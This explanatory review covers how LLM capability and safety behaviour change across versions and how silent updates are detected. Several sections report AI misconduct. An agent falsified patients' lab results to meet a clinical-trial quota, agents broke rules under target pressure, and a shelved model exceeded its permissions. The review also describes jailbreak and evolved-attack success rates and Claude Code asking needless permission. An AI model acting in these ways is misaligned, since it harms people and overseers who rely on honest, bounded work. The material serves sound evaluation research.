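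Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) made the best-known comparison of this kind in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* Through OpenAI's API, they sent identical prompts to the March 2023 and June 2023 snapshots of GPT-4 and the older GPT-3.5, with randomness set low. According to the first version of their paper, GPT-4's accuracy at recognising prime numbers had fallen from 97.6% to 2.4%. Confino (2023) reported in Fortune that ChatGPT had gone from 98% to 2% on a simple maths problem in a few months.

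Chen and colleagues' revised study covers eight tasks and adds 500 composite (non-prime) numbers to the original 500 primes. The table gives GPT-4's results on seven of the tasks, in per cent. On the eighth, a set of visual puzzles, GPT-4 improved by about two points.

| Task | What counts | March | June |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or composite | Correct answer | 84.0 | 51.1 |
| Counting "happy" numbers | Correct answer | 83.6 | 35.2 |
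| Sensitive questions | Direct answer | 21.0 | 5.0 |
| Opinion survey | Any opinion given | 97.6 | 22.1 |
| Programming | Code that passes as delivered | 52.0 | 10.0 |
| Questions needing several sources | Exact answer | 1.2 | 37.8 |
| US medical licensing exam | Correct answer | 86.6 | 82.4 |

Some of the drops may be improvements. Chen and colleagues suspect that OpenAI had added stronger safety measures by June, which would explain why GPT-4 answered fewer sensitive questions. A well-known prompt that tricks the model into answering them by asking it to play an amoral chatbot also worked less often, falling from 78% of attempts in March to 31% in June.

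The falls in mathematics came largely from a change in how GPT-4 followed the prompts' instruction to think step by step. On the prime-number questions, the March snapshot wrote 638 characters on average, while the June snapshot wrote about four, usually just "No". Without that instruction, the March snapshot scored 59.6% and the June snapshot 51.0%, so most of the gap disappeared. A number is happy if repeatedly adding up the squares of its digits leads to 1, as with 13 (1 + 9 = 10, then 1 + 0 = 1). On the happy-number task, the June snapshot did slightly better than the March one without the instruction, scoring 32.0% against 27.0%.

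Formatting explains the fall in the programming score. The June snapshot put marks around its code that make it display neatly in a chat window but stop it from running. When Chen and colleagues removed everything that wasn't code, the March score stayed at 52% and the June score rose to 70%. They used only 50 problems, so this 18-point gain is within the margin of error if we treat the two runs as independent. On the questions needing several sources, formatting lowered the March score instead. GPT-4 sometimes found the right answer but did not put it in the form that the surrounding software required, so the software rejected it.

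GPT-3.5 often moved the other way. Its accuracy on the prime-number questions rose from 49.6% to 76.2% over the same three months.

### The test with only one right answer

Narayanan and Kapoor (2023), in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, pointed out that in the first version of the study, every number in the test was prime, so the right answer was always yes. They gave the models 500 composite numbers instead. The March version of GPT-4 almost always guessed that a number was prime, and the June version almost always guessed that it was composite. On a test made up only of primes, this change in guessing looks like a near-total loss of ability.

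They also doubted that the March version had been doing mathematics. It listed a number's possible divisors and then answered that none divided it evenly, without trying any. The original study had not checked whether the programming answers were correct without the extra text.

These objections rested on the argument that capability comes from pretraining, so cheap and frequent fine-tuning should change a model's behaviour more than its capability. In a talk that October, Narayanan and Kapoor added that GPT-4 now needed slightly different prompts to bring out the same capability. The argument fits 2023 better than today, because companies such as Cursor now use far more computing power for training after pretraining, partly to add capability.

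The revised study added composite numbers and checked the code. If the results for the original 500 primes did not change, the June snapshot classified 12 primes and 499 composites correctly, for a total of 51.1%, and the March snapshot classified 488 primes and 352 composites correctly. The March snapshot was therefore not calling every number prime.

But the composites in the revision were much easier to identify than those used by Narayanan and Kapoor, who had removed every number with a factor below 30 to rule out shortcuts such as checking the last digit. Chen and colleagues drew theirs evenly from all the composites between 1,000 and 20,000, and roughly 95% of those have a factor below 30. Someone who called a number composite if it ended in 5 or an even digit, and prime otherwise, would score about 84%, the same as GPT-4 in March. The revised test therefore doesn't show that the March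 version could recognise a prime.

The happy numbers task is better evidence because it has no obvious shortcut of this kind. Writing out the steps raised the March version's score from 27.0% to 83.6%, so that version could do the task. The June version rarely wrote out the steps, so its score of 35.2% measures its behaviour rather than its capability. To learn whether it had lost the capability, researchers would have needed a prompt that got it to write out the steps again.

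### ChatGPT-5 in August and October 2025

*LLM Spirals of Delusion* (Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues, 2026) studied how ChatGPT responds to people who show signs of delusional or conspiratorial thinking. Another model, Kimi K2, simulated the user in 20-turn conversations, starting from 14 opening messages. Graders looked for four helpful behaviours, such as disagreeing or suggesting outside help, and four harmful ones, such as flattery or treating a delusion as true. They rated the strength of each instance from 1 to 3.

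The researchers ran their tests in early October 2025 and compared them with August results on the same 14 openings from an existing benchmark, SpiralBench. ChatGPT-5's harmful behaviour outweighed its helpful behaviour by about ten to one in August, but in October the helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful by the same order of magnitude.

Those figures come from GPT-5's grading. Human graders marked only the October conversations, scoring them 5.05 for helpful behaviour and 1.95 for harmful, or about 2.6 to 1. They agreed with GPT-5 on the direction, but the size of the reversal depends on the grader.

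A change in the simulated user or the grader would probably have moved GPT-4o's scores too, but its scores through the API were about the same in August and October. With so few conversations, chance could have shifted ChatGPT-5's scores somewhat, but it is very unlikely to have moved them from one extreme to the other.

"ChatGPT-5" in this comparison means gpt-5-chat-latest, an alias in OpenAI's API, not the ChatGPT app. Developers can expect an alias to change, and it can behave differently from the app. When Kirgis and colleagues tested GPT-4o in October, its harmful-behaviour score was 12.70 through the API and 7.40 in the app. They have no August conversations from the app, so it is unclear whether people using it experienced the same reversal.

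OpenAI may have disclosed the update. On October 3, it announced a new version of GPT-5 Instant that it had trained to recognise distress better. If the October tests ran on that version, the reversal is roughly what OpenAI intended. If they ran on an earlier one, some other change between August and October must explain the reversal.

### An effect that vanished and came back

*A Diagnostic Framework and Multi-Evaluator Audit of Evaluator-Driven Preference Dynamics* (Liu, 2026) reports a larger change. Liu built an agent that answers questions in one of eleven styles, such as working step by step or using analogies. GPT-4o judged whether each answer was better than one in a standard style. The agent used a style more often after it won a comparison and less often after it lost.

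Liu tested whether preferences learned on one kind of task carry over to another. One copy of the agent trained on text tasks and then on image tasks, with the images given as text descriptions. Another copy trained only on the image tasks. The "coupling coefficient" is the distance between the two copies' final preferences, divided by the overall size of the second copy's preferences. Zero means that the text training had no effect on the final preferences, and Liu calls anything above 0.5 strong.

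Liu requested the same dated snapshot, gpt-4o-2024-08-06, in May and June 2026. The coefficient averaged 1.18 over eight runs in May and was exactly zero in all eight runs in June. Liu concludes that the only plausible explanation is a silent update by OpenAI, citing a test showing that chance would produce such a difference less than once in 10,000 tries.

The test makes chance very unlikely but does not address other possible causes. Liu reached GPT-4o through an intermediary called api2d, and a fault or a substituted model there would have looked the same as a change at OpenAI. The exact zeros are also suspicious because the agent picks its styles partly at random, so even a judge with no preferences should leave the two copies slightly different. Eight exact zeros would be expected if the judge's verdicts never reached the agent and its preferences never moved. In a separate check, GPT-4o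 produced zeros for both preference and accuracy, and Liu excluded that result as a "data artifact".

Liu's follow-up makes a silent update even less likely. On June 27, Liu repeated the experiment with the same snapshot through another service, DMXAPI, and found the effect again, with averages between about 0.95 and 1.25. If OpenAI had changed the snapshot, DMXAPI should also have given zeros, unless OpenAI undid the change within a few weeks. Liu treats the result as proof that the effect is real and that version drift caused the zeros, but a failure somewhere in the first setup is a simpler explanation for them. The eight June runs would all have shared that failure, so they are closer to one observation than to eight.

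### Other causes of apparent drift

A model can give different answers to the same question without any change in the service. Chen and colleagues measured this for the opinion survey by running each GPT-3.5 snapshot twice, a null test of the kind Kaplan recommends. The two runs differed on 2.8% of answers for the March snapshot and 7.0% for the June snapshot. Between March and June, 27% of answers changed, so most of that change was a real difference between the versions.

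Exact wording is a much noisier measure. In *Quantifying non-deterministic drift in large language models*, Nicholson (2026) sent the same prompts to GPT-4o mini 20 or 30 times with randomness set to zero. The number of different answers was still about 24% of the number of runs. The study is small, and many of these answers probably meant the same thing, but anyone who counted changes in wording as drift would find drift every day.

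Average scores can also understate how much a model's answers change. GPT-4's score on the medical exam fell about four points between March and June, but 12.2% of its answers were different. The June version corrected some earlier mistakes but got a larger number of previously right answers wrong.

The people or models that mark the answers may change too. If a tester uses a judge model under an alias, an update to the judge can raise or lower every score even though the tested model stays the same. Kirgis and colleagues avoided this by using a dated snapshot of GPT-5. Human graders can also disagree with each other. In that study, two people scored the same conversation turns, and their overall scores for harmful and helpful behaviour had a correlation of only 0.52.

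Then there are faults in the machinery that runs the model. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three bugs that overlapped in August and September 2025:

- From August 5, some requests to Claude Sonnet 4 went to servers set up for much longer inputs, which made the answers worse. At first this affected 0.8% of requests. A routine change in how Anthropic spread the load then raised it to 16% in the worst hour, on August 31.
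- From August 25, an error on one type of chip occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions, or obvious mistakes into code.
- Another change deployed that week set off a hidden fault in a compiler, the software that prepares a program for a chip. The system sometimes discarded the most likely next word altogether.

Anthropic's tests missed these problems, partly because Claude often recovers from a single mistake. A small routing fault is also hard to find by testing. If 0.8% of requests were misrouted, about four questions in a 500-question test would go to the wrong servers. If accuracy on those questions fell from 80% to 40%, the total score would drop by about 0.3 percentage points. With 16% of requests misrouted, the same fall in accuracy would lower the score by 6.4 points.

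Individual users could get much worse results than the average, because once one of their requests had gone to the wrong server, the next was likely to go there too. During those weeks, people online could truthfully report opposite experiences of the same model.

### Claude Code in the spring of 2026

Several such causes can combine. In April 2026, Anthropic traced weeks of complaints about Claude Code's decline to the change in default effort, the bug in idle sessions and the limit on answer length.

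| In force | Change | Models | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 4 to April 7 | Default reasoning effort lowered from high to medium | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Faster answers, slightly less capable in Anthropic's tests |
| March 26 to April 10 | Bug that kept deleting earlier reasoning after an idle hour | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 | Forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools |
| April 16 to April 20 | Prompt limiting the length of answers | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 | A 3% drop on one test |

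Anthropic explained the lower effort setting in a message inside the product, but it could not tell users about the bug, which it had not yet found. The bug also made the program process more text from scratch, and Anthropic believes this is why some users hit their usage limits sooner than expected.

Each change affected different people at different times, so together they looked like a general, erratic decline. Anthropic began investigating in early March but at first couldn't distinguish the complaints from the usual variation in feedback. Two unrelated experiments, one of them internal-only, then made the bug hard to reproduce, and staff took more than a week to find its cause.

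The most detailed user account of a decline came from Stella Laurenzo, an AI director at the chip company AMD, who analysed more than 6,800 coding sessions. TechRadar's *Claude cannot be trusted to perform complex engineering tasks* reports that she dated the decline to about February. Her team automatically checked for moments when Claude gave up early, dodged responsibility or asked for unnecessary permission. The check found none in early March and about ten a day afterwards. In April the trade site Techzine reported that she also believed Claude had been reasoning less deeply since the start of the year.

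Others pointed to falling benchmark scores as proof that the model had changed. The researcher Paul Calcraft objected that the earlier and later scores came from different sets of questions. He found only small differences on the questions that appeared in both sets.

The users were right that Claude Code had become worse. Many were also right that it was working with less reasoning, since one change reduced how much reasoning it produced and another deleted reasoning it had already done. The jump in Laurenzo's automatic check fits the first change, made on March 4. According to Anthropic, users were wrong to blame the model itself. The programmer Simon Willison accepts this account, writing on his blog that the complaints had a real basis but the fault lay in the software around the models (Willison, 2026). Outsiders still have only Anthropic's word that the weights stayed the same.

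The three changes don't explain all of the complaints. The decline Laurenzo reported began in February, before any of them. One possible reason is a setting, dated February 12, that hid Claude's reasoning from the user's screen. Boris Cherny, who is responsible for Claude Code at Anthropic, replied to her analysis on Hacker News (as bcherny) that the setting affected only the display. If so, someone studying the visible reasoning could have thought the hidden reasoning was missing.

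The case of a user whose sessions were already running at high effort is harder to dismiss. Cherny told the user that Claude had produced no reasoning on the turns where it invented facts, such as an API version. He suspected a feature that lets the model decide how much to reason on each turn. Anthropic did not include this feature among the three causes it later listed, so either the company decided that it was not a problem or the list is incomplete. Fortune (2026) quoted users who remained distrustful after reading Anthropic's explanation.

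All three changes affected Claude Code and related products but not the API, so a researcher who sent Claude the same questions through the API every week would have recorded a steady score.

### Why two tests can't show a trend or a plateau

Suppose someone had tested Opus 4.6 in Claude Code at its default settings on just two days that spring. A comparison of March 1 with March 30 would probably have shown a decline. A comparison of March 30 with April 12 would have shown an improvement, because Anthropic had by then reversed the effort change and fixed the bug. A comparison of March 1 with April 12 would have shown no difference due to these changes. All three comparisons would have been accurate, but someone who made only the last one might have concluded that the product was stable.

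People rarely choose test dates at random. They tend to test a product when it seems to be getting worse. If they test it during a bad week, the next test will often look like a recovery.

Two results can't show whether a service is changing steadily, levelling off or cycling, because all three patterns can pass through the same two points. Extending a straight line through them doesn't help. If GPT-4's accuracy on the prime-number questions had kept falling by 33 points every three months, it would have reached 18% in September 2023, far worse than tossing a coin.

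Showing a plateau requires comparing successive changes in score, which takes at least three tests, and three are usually not enough. With 500 questions per test and a score of about 80%, the difference between two tests has a margin of error of about five points. Subtracting one difference from the next to see whether progress has slowed combines the errors of all three tests, counting the middle one twice, and raises the margin to almost nine points. Getting it back down to five takes about 1,500 questions per test. Asking the March and June snapshots many more questions would measure the gap between those two versions very precisely, but it would provide no information about later versions.

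A steady score also means little unless the model was being updated between the tests. A dated snapshot, such as the one Liu asked for, should score about the same each time, however fast the rest of the lineage is changing.

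## Comparisons of successive releases

Developers give most new models new names, so outsiders can compare GPT-5 with GPT-4o, or one Claude model with the next. These comparisons cover more years than repeated tests of one service whose name stays the same. Capability has risen from release to release with no sign of levelling off. Behaviour, such as refusing harmful requests, has improved in some model series and worsened in others.

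### One scale for many benchmarks

A benchmark stops being useful once models answer nearly everything correctly, so few benchmarks can track successive models for years. Epoch AI's *Overview* of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) explains how the research organisation combines 41 benchmarks. Scores from a model tested on both an old benchmark and a new one show how much harder the new one is, and many such overlaps allow all the scores to be put on one scale.

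Epoch AI's *Methodology* gives the formula:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores rise around that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. Epoch estimates all three numbers from the scores, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet is at 130 and GPT-5 is at 150. The upward trend is not built into the method, because the method uses no information about time or computing, as *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), the paper behind the index, points out.

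The formula also shows how scores on a single benchmark can level off while models keep improving. ARC-AGI, a set of abstract visual puzzles, has a difficulty of 145.4 and a slope of 0.21. A model that improves from 140 to 150 on the index gains almost 50 percentage points on the puzzles. The next ten index points add 23 percentage points, and the ten after that add 4.

Whether progress seems to be slowing depends partly on the unit, as with the two fitness scales for bacteria. Epoch AI intends equal steps on its index to be equally impressive. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, measured by how long a skilled person would need. Epoch AI says that when it launched the index, a gain of five points went with roughly a doubling of the time horizon. Steady progress on the index would then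 mean exponential growth in task length.

### OpenAI's and Anthropic's models since 2023

The table follows OpenAI's best models. The scores for GPT-4 and o1 come from Epoch AI's analysis of the speed of progress, and the score for GPT-6 Astra comes from a page Epoch published in September 2026.

| Model | Released | ECI | Points per year since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | |
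| o1 | December 2024 | 142.3 | about 9 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150 | about 12 |
| GPT-6 Astra | September 2026 | 167 | about 16 |

These rates show no slowdown, but they are rough. Epoch's estimate for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, for example, has an interval from 151.5 to 158.4. If o1's score were three points too low, the rate would have fallen from about 11 points a year before o1 to 7 after it. The latest rate is more certain. Even if GPT-6 Astra's score were three points too high, OpenAI's models would have gained about 13 points a year since GPT-5, compared with 10 a year between GPT-4 and GPT-5.

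According to Epoch AI, the best score on the index across all companies grew 90% faster after April 2024 than before. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that this score had risen by 14 points a year over the previous two years.

Just before that acceleration, in early 2024, progress seemed to have stopped, judging only by the highest score. Epoch AI reports that GPT-4 held the highest score for roughly a year after its release, and that no model since has led for much more than three months.

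*Time Horizon 1.1*, METR's January 2026 table, gives a time horizon of 60 minutes for Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. METR later corrected its method, which lowered recent values by up to 20%. Even with a 20% cut to the Opus 4.5 figure, the horizon would have doubled about twice in nine months. Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours in February 2026, and an early version of Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, and the horizons had not levelled off before reaching that point.

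A lineage can also improve in ways that a capability score doesn't measure. OpenAI released a new flagship, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November 2026. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that it scores 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. These are the company's own figures. The index would reflect the higher score but not the lower cost, and a company could keep making its models cheaper long after their scores stopped rising.

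### Why these series don't isolate selection

These figures don't show what continued selection does to one model, because companies pretrain new base models, spend more on computing and change their training methods between releases. For example, o1 works through a problem at length before answering, whereas GPT-4 answered directly. Epoch AI notes that the acceleration in 2024 roughly coincided with the rise of such reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning.

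The whole rise could therefore have happened without any contribution from choosing among checkpoints. It is as if Lenski had replaced the bacteria with a better strain and added more glucose between measurements.

Separating these causes requires successive models with the same base and amount of training. Cursor's Composer 2 and 2.5 share a base, but Cursor trained 2.5 much more. Scores can also be misleading because developers can optimise a model for particular benchmarks. Epoch AI acknowledges that this can make the index overestimate some models.

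### Attacks on eight multimodal models

Records of behaviour are much shorter. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (Ford, Van Doren and Dix, 2026) compares four multimodal models, which accept both text and images, with their successors. Professional red teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses, wrote 726 prompts designed to get harmful answers. Half combined text with an image, and the other half made the same requests in text alone. The researchers gave every model the same prompts, and people rated how harmful each answer was. The attack success rate is the percentage of prompts that produced a harmful answer.

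| Older and newer model | Older (%) | Newer (%) | Change in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and GPT-5 | 19 | 27 | +8 |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 and 4.5 | 9 | 19 | +10 |
| Pixtral 12B and Pixtral Large | 62 | 55 | −7 |
| Qwen VL Plus and Qwen Omni | 39 | 34 | −5 |

These changes are in percentage points, although the paper uses a per cent sign. In relative terms, the success rate against Claude more than doubled, while the rate against Pixtral fell by about a ninth.

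The paper is also inconsistent about the older models. Its main text puts GPT-4o at 6.7% for prompts with images and 4.3% for text, and Claude Sonnet 3.5 below 3% for both. With those figures, the rise would be about 21 points for GPT and at least 16 for Claude. Qwen VL Plus would average 34%, so Qwen would not have improved. GPT and Claude became easier to attack under both sets of figures, but by different amounts.

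The raters also changed. Seventeen people rated the older models' answers, and twelve rated the newer models' answers but did not rerate the older ones. A stricter second group could explain part of a rise in a model's rate, but it would have raised every model's rate, and the rates for Pixtral and Qwen fell, at least in the table.

Refusals probably explain some of the difference. Ford and colleagues counted refusals as "not at all harmful", and the newer GPT and Claude models refused much less often. A company that trains a model to refuse fewer harmless requests may also make it answer some harmful ones. Because the researchers tested the models through the companies' APIs, they could not tell changes in the weights from changes in the filters.

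### Four generations of Gemma

In *Non-Monotonic Safety Alignment Across Gemma Generations*, Mitra (2026) compared more than two successive generations of Gemma, Google's family of open models. He had a program evolve new attacks against each generation instead of using fixed prompts. The program varied the strategy, the disguise of the text and the kind of harm, and kept the best attack for each combination. A small language model judged whether each answer was harmful. Mitra ran the search three times per generation, with different random seeds.

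| Successful attacks (%) | Gemma 1 | Gemma 2 | Gemma 3 | Gemma 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All evolved attacks | 21.3 ± 3.7 | 19.0 ± 10.6 | 33.7 ± 1.3 | 12.3 ± 4.2 |
| Cybercrime only | 70.4 | 47.2 | 83.3 | 1.9 |
| Misinformation only | 7.4 | 16.7 | 79.6 | 52.8 |
| Original prompts, without evolution | 5.2 | 5.2 | 11.3 | 4.6 |

The numbers after the ± signs are standard deviations across the three runs. Gemma 3's best run was worse than the worst run of either Gemma 2 or Gemma 4. But comparing two models involves only six results, which can be divided into two groups of three in 20 ways, and two of those completely separate the high results from the low ones. Chance alone would therefore produce such a split 10% of the time, and Mitra does not claim statistical significance.

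He had claimed it in the first version of the paper because of an error in his program. That version also counted every answer that wasn't a refusal as a successful attack, which made the rates two to three times as high. In the corrected version, from November 2026, Gemma 3 is still the most vulnerable generation and Gemma 4 the least. The judge remains a weak point, as a larger model agreed with it on only 34 of 46 answers that the judge had labelled harmful.

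Gemma 4 is the safest generation on average, and the cybercrime attacks almost always failed against it. But attacks seeking misinformation succeeded about three times as often as they had against Gemma 2. The success rate of these attacks varied widely between runs of Gemma 4, so the size of the increase is uncertain.

A tester who reused only old attacks would also have wrongly concluded that the weakness had nearly disappeared in Gemma 4. Attacks evolved against Gemma 3 succeeded only 2.4% of the time on Gemma 4, while newly evolved ones succeeded 12.3% of the time.

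Mitra suspects that adding image input to Gemma 3 disrupted its safety training. Gemma 4 also accepts images, so any such damage was repairable. But the tested models also grew from 7 billion to 31 billion weights over the four generations, and Google changed the training in ways that outsiders can't see.

### Agents under pressure to meet a target

Unlike these two studies, *A Benchmark for Evaluating Outcome-Driven Constraint Violations in Autonomous AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2025; since extended to 2026 models) gave the models a job to do. It put AI agents in 40 simulated workplaces where breaking a rule was the easy way to reach a target. In one, an agent had to invite 50 eligible patients to a clinical trial, but only 30 qualified. MiniMax-M2.7 rewrote the laboratory results of 25 others so that they would qualify.

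Li and colleagues compared nine models with their predecessors in workplace scenarios. Each scenario had two versions, one in which the agent was ordered to reach a target and one in which the target was only made attractive. Four language models graded each run from 0 to 5, and a median grade of at least 3 counted as a violation.

| Older and newer model | Runs with a violation (%) | Average severity |
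|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.1 and 4.20 | 40.0 → 62.8 | 1.56 → 2.56 |
| GPT-5.1 and 5.5 | 6.3 → 21.2 | 0.39 → 0.71 |
| Qwen3-30B and Qwen3.6-27B | 39.2 → 43.8 | 1.76 → 1.67 |
| Kimi K2-0905 and K2.6 | 32.5 → 33.8 | 1.47 → 1.34 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 | 1.3 → 0.0 | 0.07 → 0.01 |
| GLM-4.6 and 5.1 | 30.4 → 25.0 | 1.96 → 0.92 |
| Qwen3-Max and Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 35.4 → 28.8 | 1.49 → 1.18 |
| MiniMax-M2 and M2.7 | 42.5 → 35.9 | 1.68 → 1.37 |
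| Gemini 3.0 Pro and 3.1 Pro | 55.6 → 43.8 | 2.35 → 1.82 |

Five successors broke rules less often than their predecessors and four more often, about the split expected by chance. Only the increases in rule-breaking for Grok and GPT are clearly larger than the sampling error, and Claude's improvement comes from a single run.

The result also depends on the measure. The frequency of violations showed no pattern across the nine pairs, but average severity fell in seven of them, including two in which violations became slightly more frequent. For GLM, average severity fell by half.

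The workplace affected the results more than the model version did. In two nearly identical tasks, agents had to check whether research data met a statistical threshold. They broke the rules in 66.7% of runs when preparing a journal submission, but in only 4.5% when preparing a grant application. A slightly different selection of workplaces could therefore have changed the totals greatly. Li and colleagues tested both versions of a model in the same workplaces, which makes the comparison within each pair fairer, but a newer model might still do better in one set of workplaces and worse in another.

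### Questions that a new version gets wrong

A rising average can also hide losses in capability. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, looked for "negative flips", questions that an old version answers correctly and its successor gets wrong. They compared small open models (7 to 9 billion weights) from the Qwen, Llama, Mistral and Gemma families.

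Qwen3 scored 2.1 points higher than Qwen2.5 on 3,000 multiple-choice questions from the MMLU-Pro benchmark. It missed 365 (29%) of the 1,245 questions that Qwen2.5 had answered correctly, but correctly answered about 428 that Qwen2.5 had missed. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, it missed only 2.6% of the problems Qwen2.5 had solved.

An answer can flip without the model having lost knowledge, because MMLU-Pro questions are multiple choice, with up to ten options, and a model can guess. If Qwen2.5 either knew the answer or picked one of ten at random, about 16% of its correct answers were lucky guesses. New guesses would turn most of those into errors, enough to account for about half of the flips. Real models don't divide their answers so neatly into knowledge and guesses, but the calculation shows why the flip rate needs a null test.

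Sheng and Lu tested several signals that might let a user predict the flips without checking every answer, such as the new model's confidence and how much the two versions differed in the probability they assigned to the same text. The new model's confidence was the best predictor for multiple-choice questions and simpler mathematics, while comparisons between versions helped more often with harder mathematics and programming. Combining several comparisons rarely did better than using the best one.

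Even the good signals were less useful in practice, because users usually don't know which questions the old model got right. Among MMLU-Pro questions the old model had answered correctly, the new model's confidence distinguished a question that flipped from one that did not 82% to 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Without knowing which questions the old model had answered correctly, the figure fell to between 59% and 63%.

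The researchers also tried sending the riskiest 10% of questions back to the old model. In three trials using comparisons between versions, this raised accuracy by 1.8 points in one, made no difference in another and lowered it by 0.3 points in the third. They had picked the signals after seeing the results, so a real service would probably do less well. The signals also require access to a model's internal probabilities, which most users of commercial models don't have. For now, asking the questions again is the reliable way to find out which answers an update has broken.

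### Versions that never come out

All of these studies compare models that passed their developers' release tests. Outsiders don't see the models that failed, so the public record is a biased sample of what training produces.

The record has a recent gap because OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October 2026. Reuters reported the decision that September, citing The Wall Street Journal. In internal tests, the model had not reliably stayed within its permissions. GPT-6.2 Astra followed in November, and OpenAI compares it with GPT-6 Astra, two versions earlier. OpenAI compares the smaller GPT-6.2 Sol with GPT-6.1 Sol, which was released.

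OpenAI rates GPT-6.2 Astra "critical" for cybersecurity risk, according to InfoCity's *OpenAI представила флагманские модели GPT-6.2 Astra и Sol* (2026). It is also the first of OpenAI's public models to be rated "high" for the ability to speed up the development of new AI. The Russian-language site adds that OpenAI extended its monitoring and tightened its filters. If outside tests find that GPT-6.2 Astra behaves better than GPT-6 Astra, the improvement may come from these safeguards rather than from changes to the weights.

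Release tests can make a changing trait look stable. In an invented example, five successive candidate models break rules in 10%, 14%, 25%, 12% and 28% of test runs, and the company releases only those below 20%. This limit keeps the public figures low. Outsiders see only 10%, 14% and 12%, and may conclude that the trait has levelled off when training may still be pushing it upward.

Some candidates also pass a release test by luck. A model that really breaks rules 22% of the time would score below 20% in more than a quarter of tests of 80 runs. An outsider who later measured 22% might think the model had changed since its release.

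Rejecting a version doesn't necessarily remove it from the lineage. If OpenAI made GPT-6.2 Astra by further training the shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, the earlier model's traits could persist in the weights. The shelved model would then count as having offspring in the Price equation, even though it was never released.

### Why capability looks smoother than behaviour

Part of the contrast between steady capability and erratic behaviour comes from averaging. The index combines dozens of benchmarks, while each behaviour study uses one kind of test. If the change on a single test typically varied by ten points for reasons specific to that test, the average of 41 independent tests would vary by only about 1.6. An index of 41 behaviour tests might look smooth too, but it could hide a serious problem, just as Gemma 4's average hides misinformation.

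Companies' aims probably matter as well. Companies want nearly every capability score to rise, but they may aim for fewer harmful answers in one release and fewer needless refusals in the next.

In the workplace tests, most of the newer models committed less severe violations than their predecessors, so the contrast doesn't show that models behave worse as they become more capable. Safety also isn't a single trait that must move in one direction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 was easier to attack than Sonnet 3.5, while Claude Opus 4.7 committed no violations in 80 workplace runs. These results are compatible because they come from different models and different tests.

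A higher capability score is therefore a poor guide to how behaviour has changed. The behaviour studies can't show whether that change is levelling off, because the longest covers four generations and the third was the most vulnerable.

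## Tests that detect a change in a served model

When a model is updated silently, outsiders have to detect the change before they can compare the two versions. Researchers have built statistical tests for this, the cheapest of which costs 14 cents a year to run. In the laboratory, it detects changes that are probably far too small for users to notice, but none of the tests can show whether a model got better or worse.

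### One service on two dates

A language model usually picks each token at random according to its probabilities, so its answers to one prompt vary. But as long as nothing in the served system changes, each possible answer stays about as likely as before. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, base a hypothesis test on this. The tester sends the same prompts on two dates. P is the distribution of answers on the first date, meaning how likely each answer is, and Q is the distribution on the second. The null hypothesis is that P = Q.

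The tester measures how much the two samples differ, then calculates a p-value, the probability of a difference at least that large if the service had not changed. If the p-value is below a threshold chosen in advance, often 5%, the tester concludes that the service has changed. A test's power is its chance of detecting a real change.

### Comparing scores and texts

The most expensive method is to run a benchmark repeatedly. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) tried this with 100 multiple-choice questions on abstract algebra. Asking each question once an hour would cost $332 a year at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1. An earlier project, DailyBench, ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. A benchmark score also stays the same when a model switches from one wrong answer to another.

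Comparing the texts themselves uses more of the information in them. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had older OpenAI models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets. They measured features of each text, such as its length, its emotional tone and how predictable it was to a small language model, GPT-2, and compared these features with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov test. For each value of a feature, this test finds the share of texts in each sample at or below that value. Its statistic is the largest gap between the two shares. If 40% of the old texts and 52% of the new ones have at most 100 words, and no other length gives a wider gap, the statistic is 0.12.

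The gap in predictability between two successive OpenAI models was 0.365. With 22,000 texts in each sample, any gap above about 0.013 is significant at the 5% level, so the test easily distinguished the models. It failed to detect the newer model when that model had written only 1% of the texts in one sample. Mixing shrinks the gap in proportion, to 0.01 × 0.365, or about 0.004, which would be significant only with roughly 280,000 texts per sample. A fault like Anthropic's in August 2025, which at first misrouted 0.8% of requests, would be just as hard to detect this way.

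Gao and colleagues' test needs far fewer texts because it compares wording directly. It lines up two answers to the same prompt and counts the positions at which they have the same token or character. The distance between the samples, called the maximum mean discrepancy (MMD), is

MMD = (average matches within the first sample) + (average matches within the second) − 2 × (average matches between the samples).

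Suppose answers from the same date match in 12 of 50 positions on average, and answers from different dates match in 9. The distance is 12 + 12 − (2 × 9) = 6. If nothing had changed, the distance would be close to zero.

With 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each, the test had a median power of 77.4% against changes such as quantization and hidden watermarks. It was much weaker at telling 32-bit weights from 16-bit ones. Gao and colleagues also used it on 31 endpoints (addresses where a provider serves one particular model) that offered Meta's Llama models in the summer of 2024. Of these, 11 differed from the weights Meta had published. Perplexity's version of one small Llama model was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5 Turbo was. Together AI's endpoints passed every test. The researchers disclose that Liang co-founded the company and say it did not see the results before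 publication.

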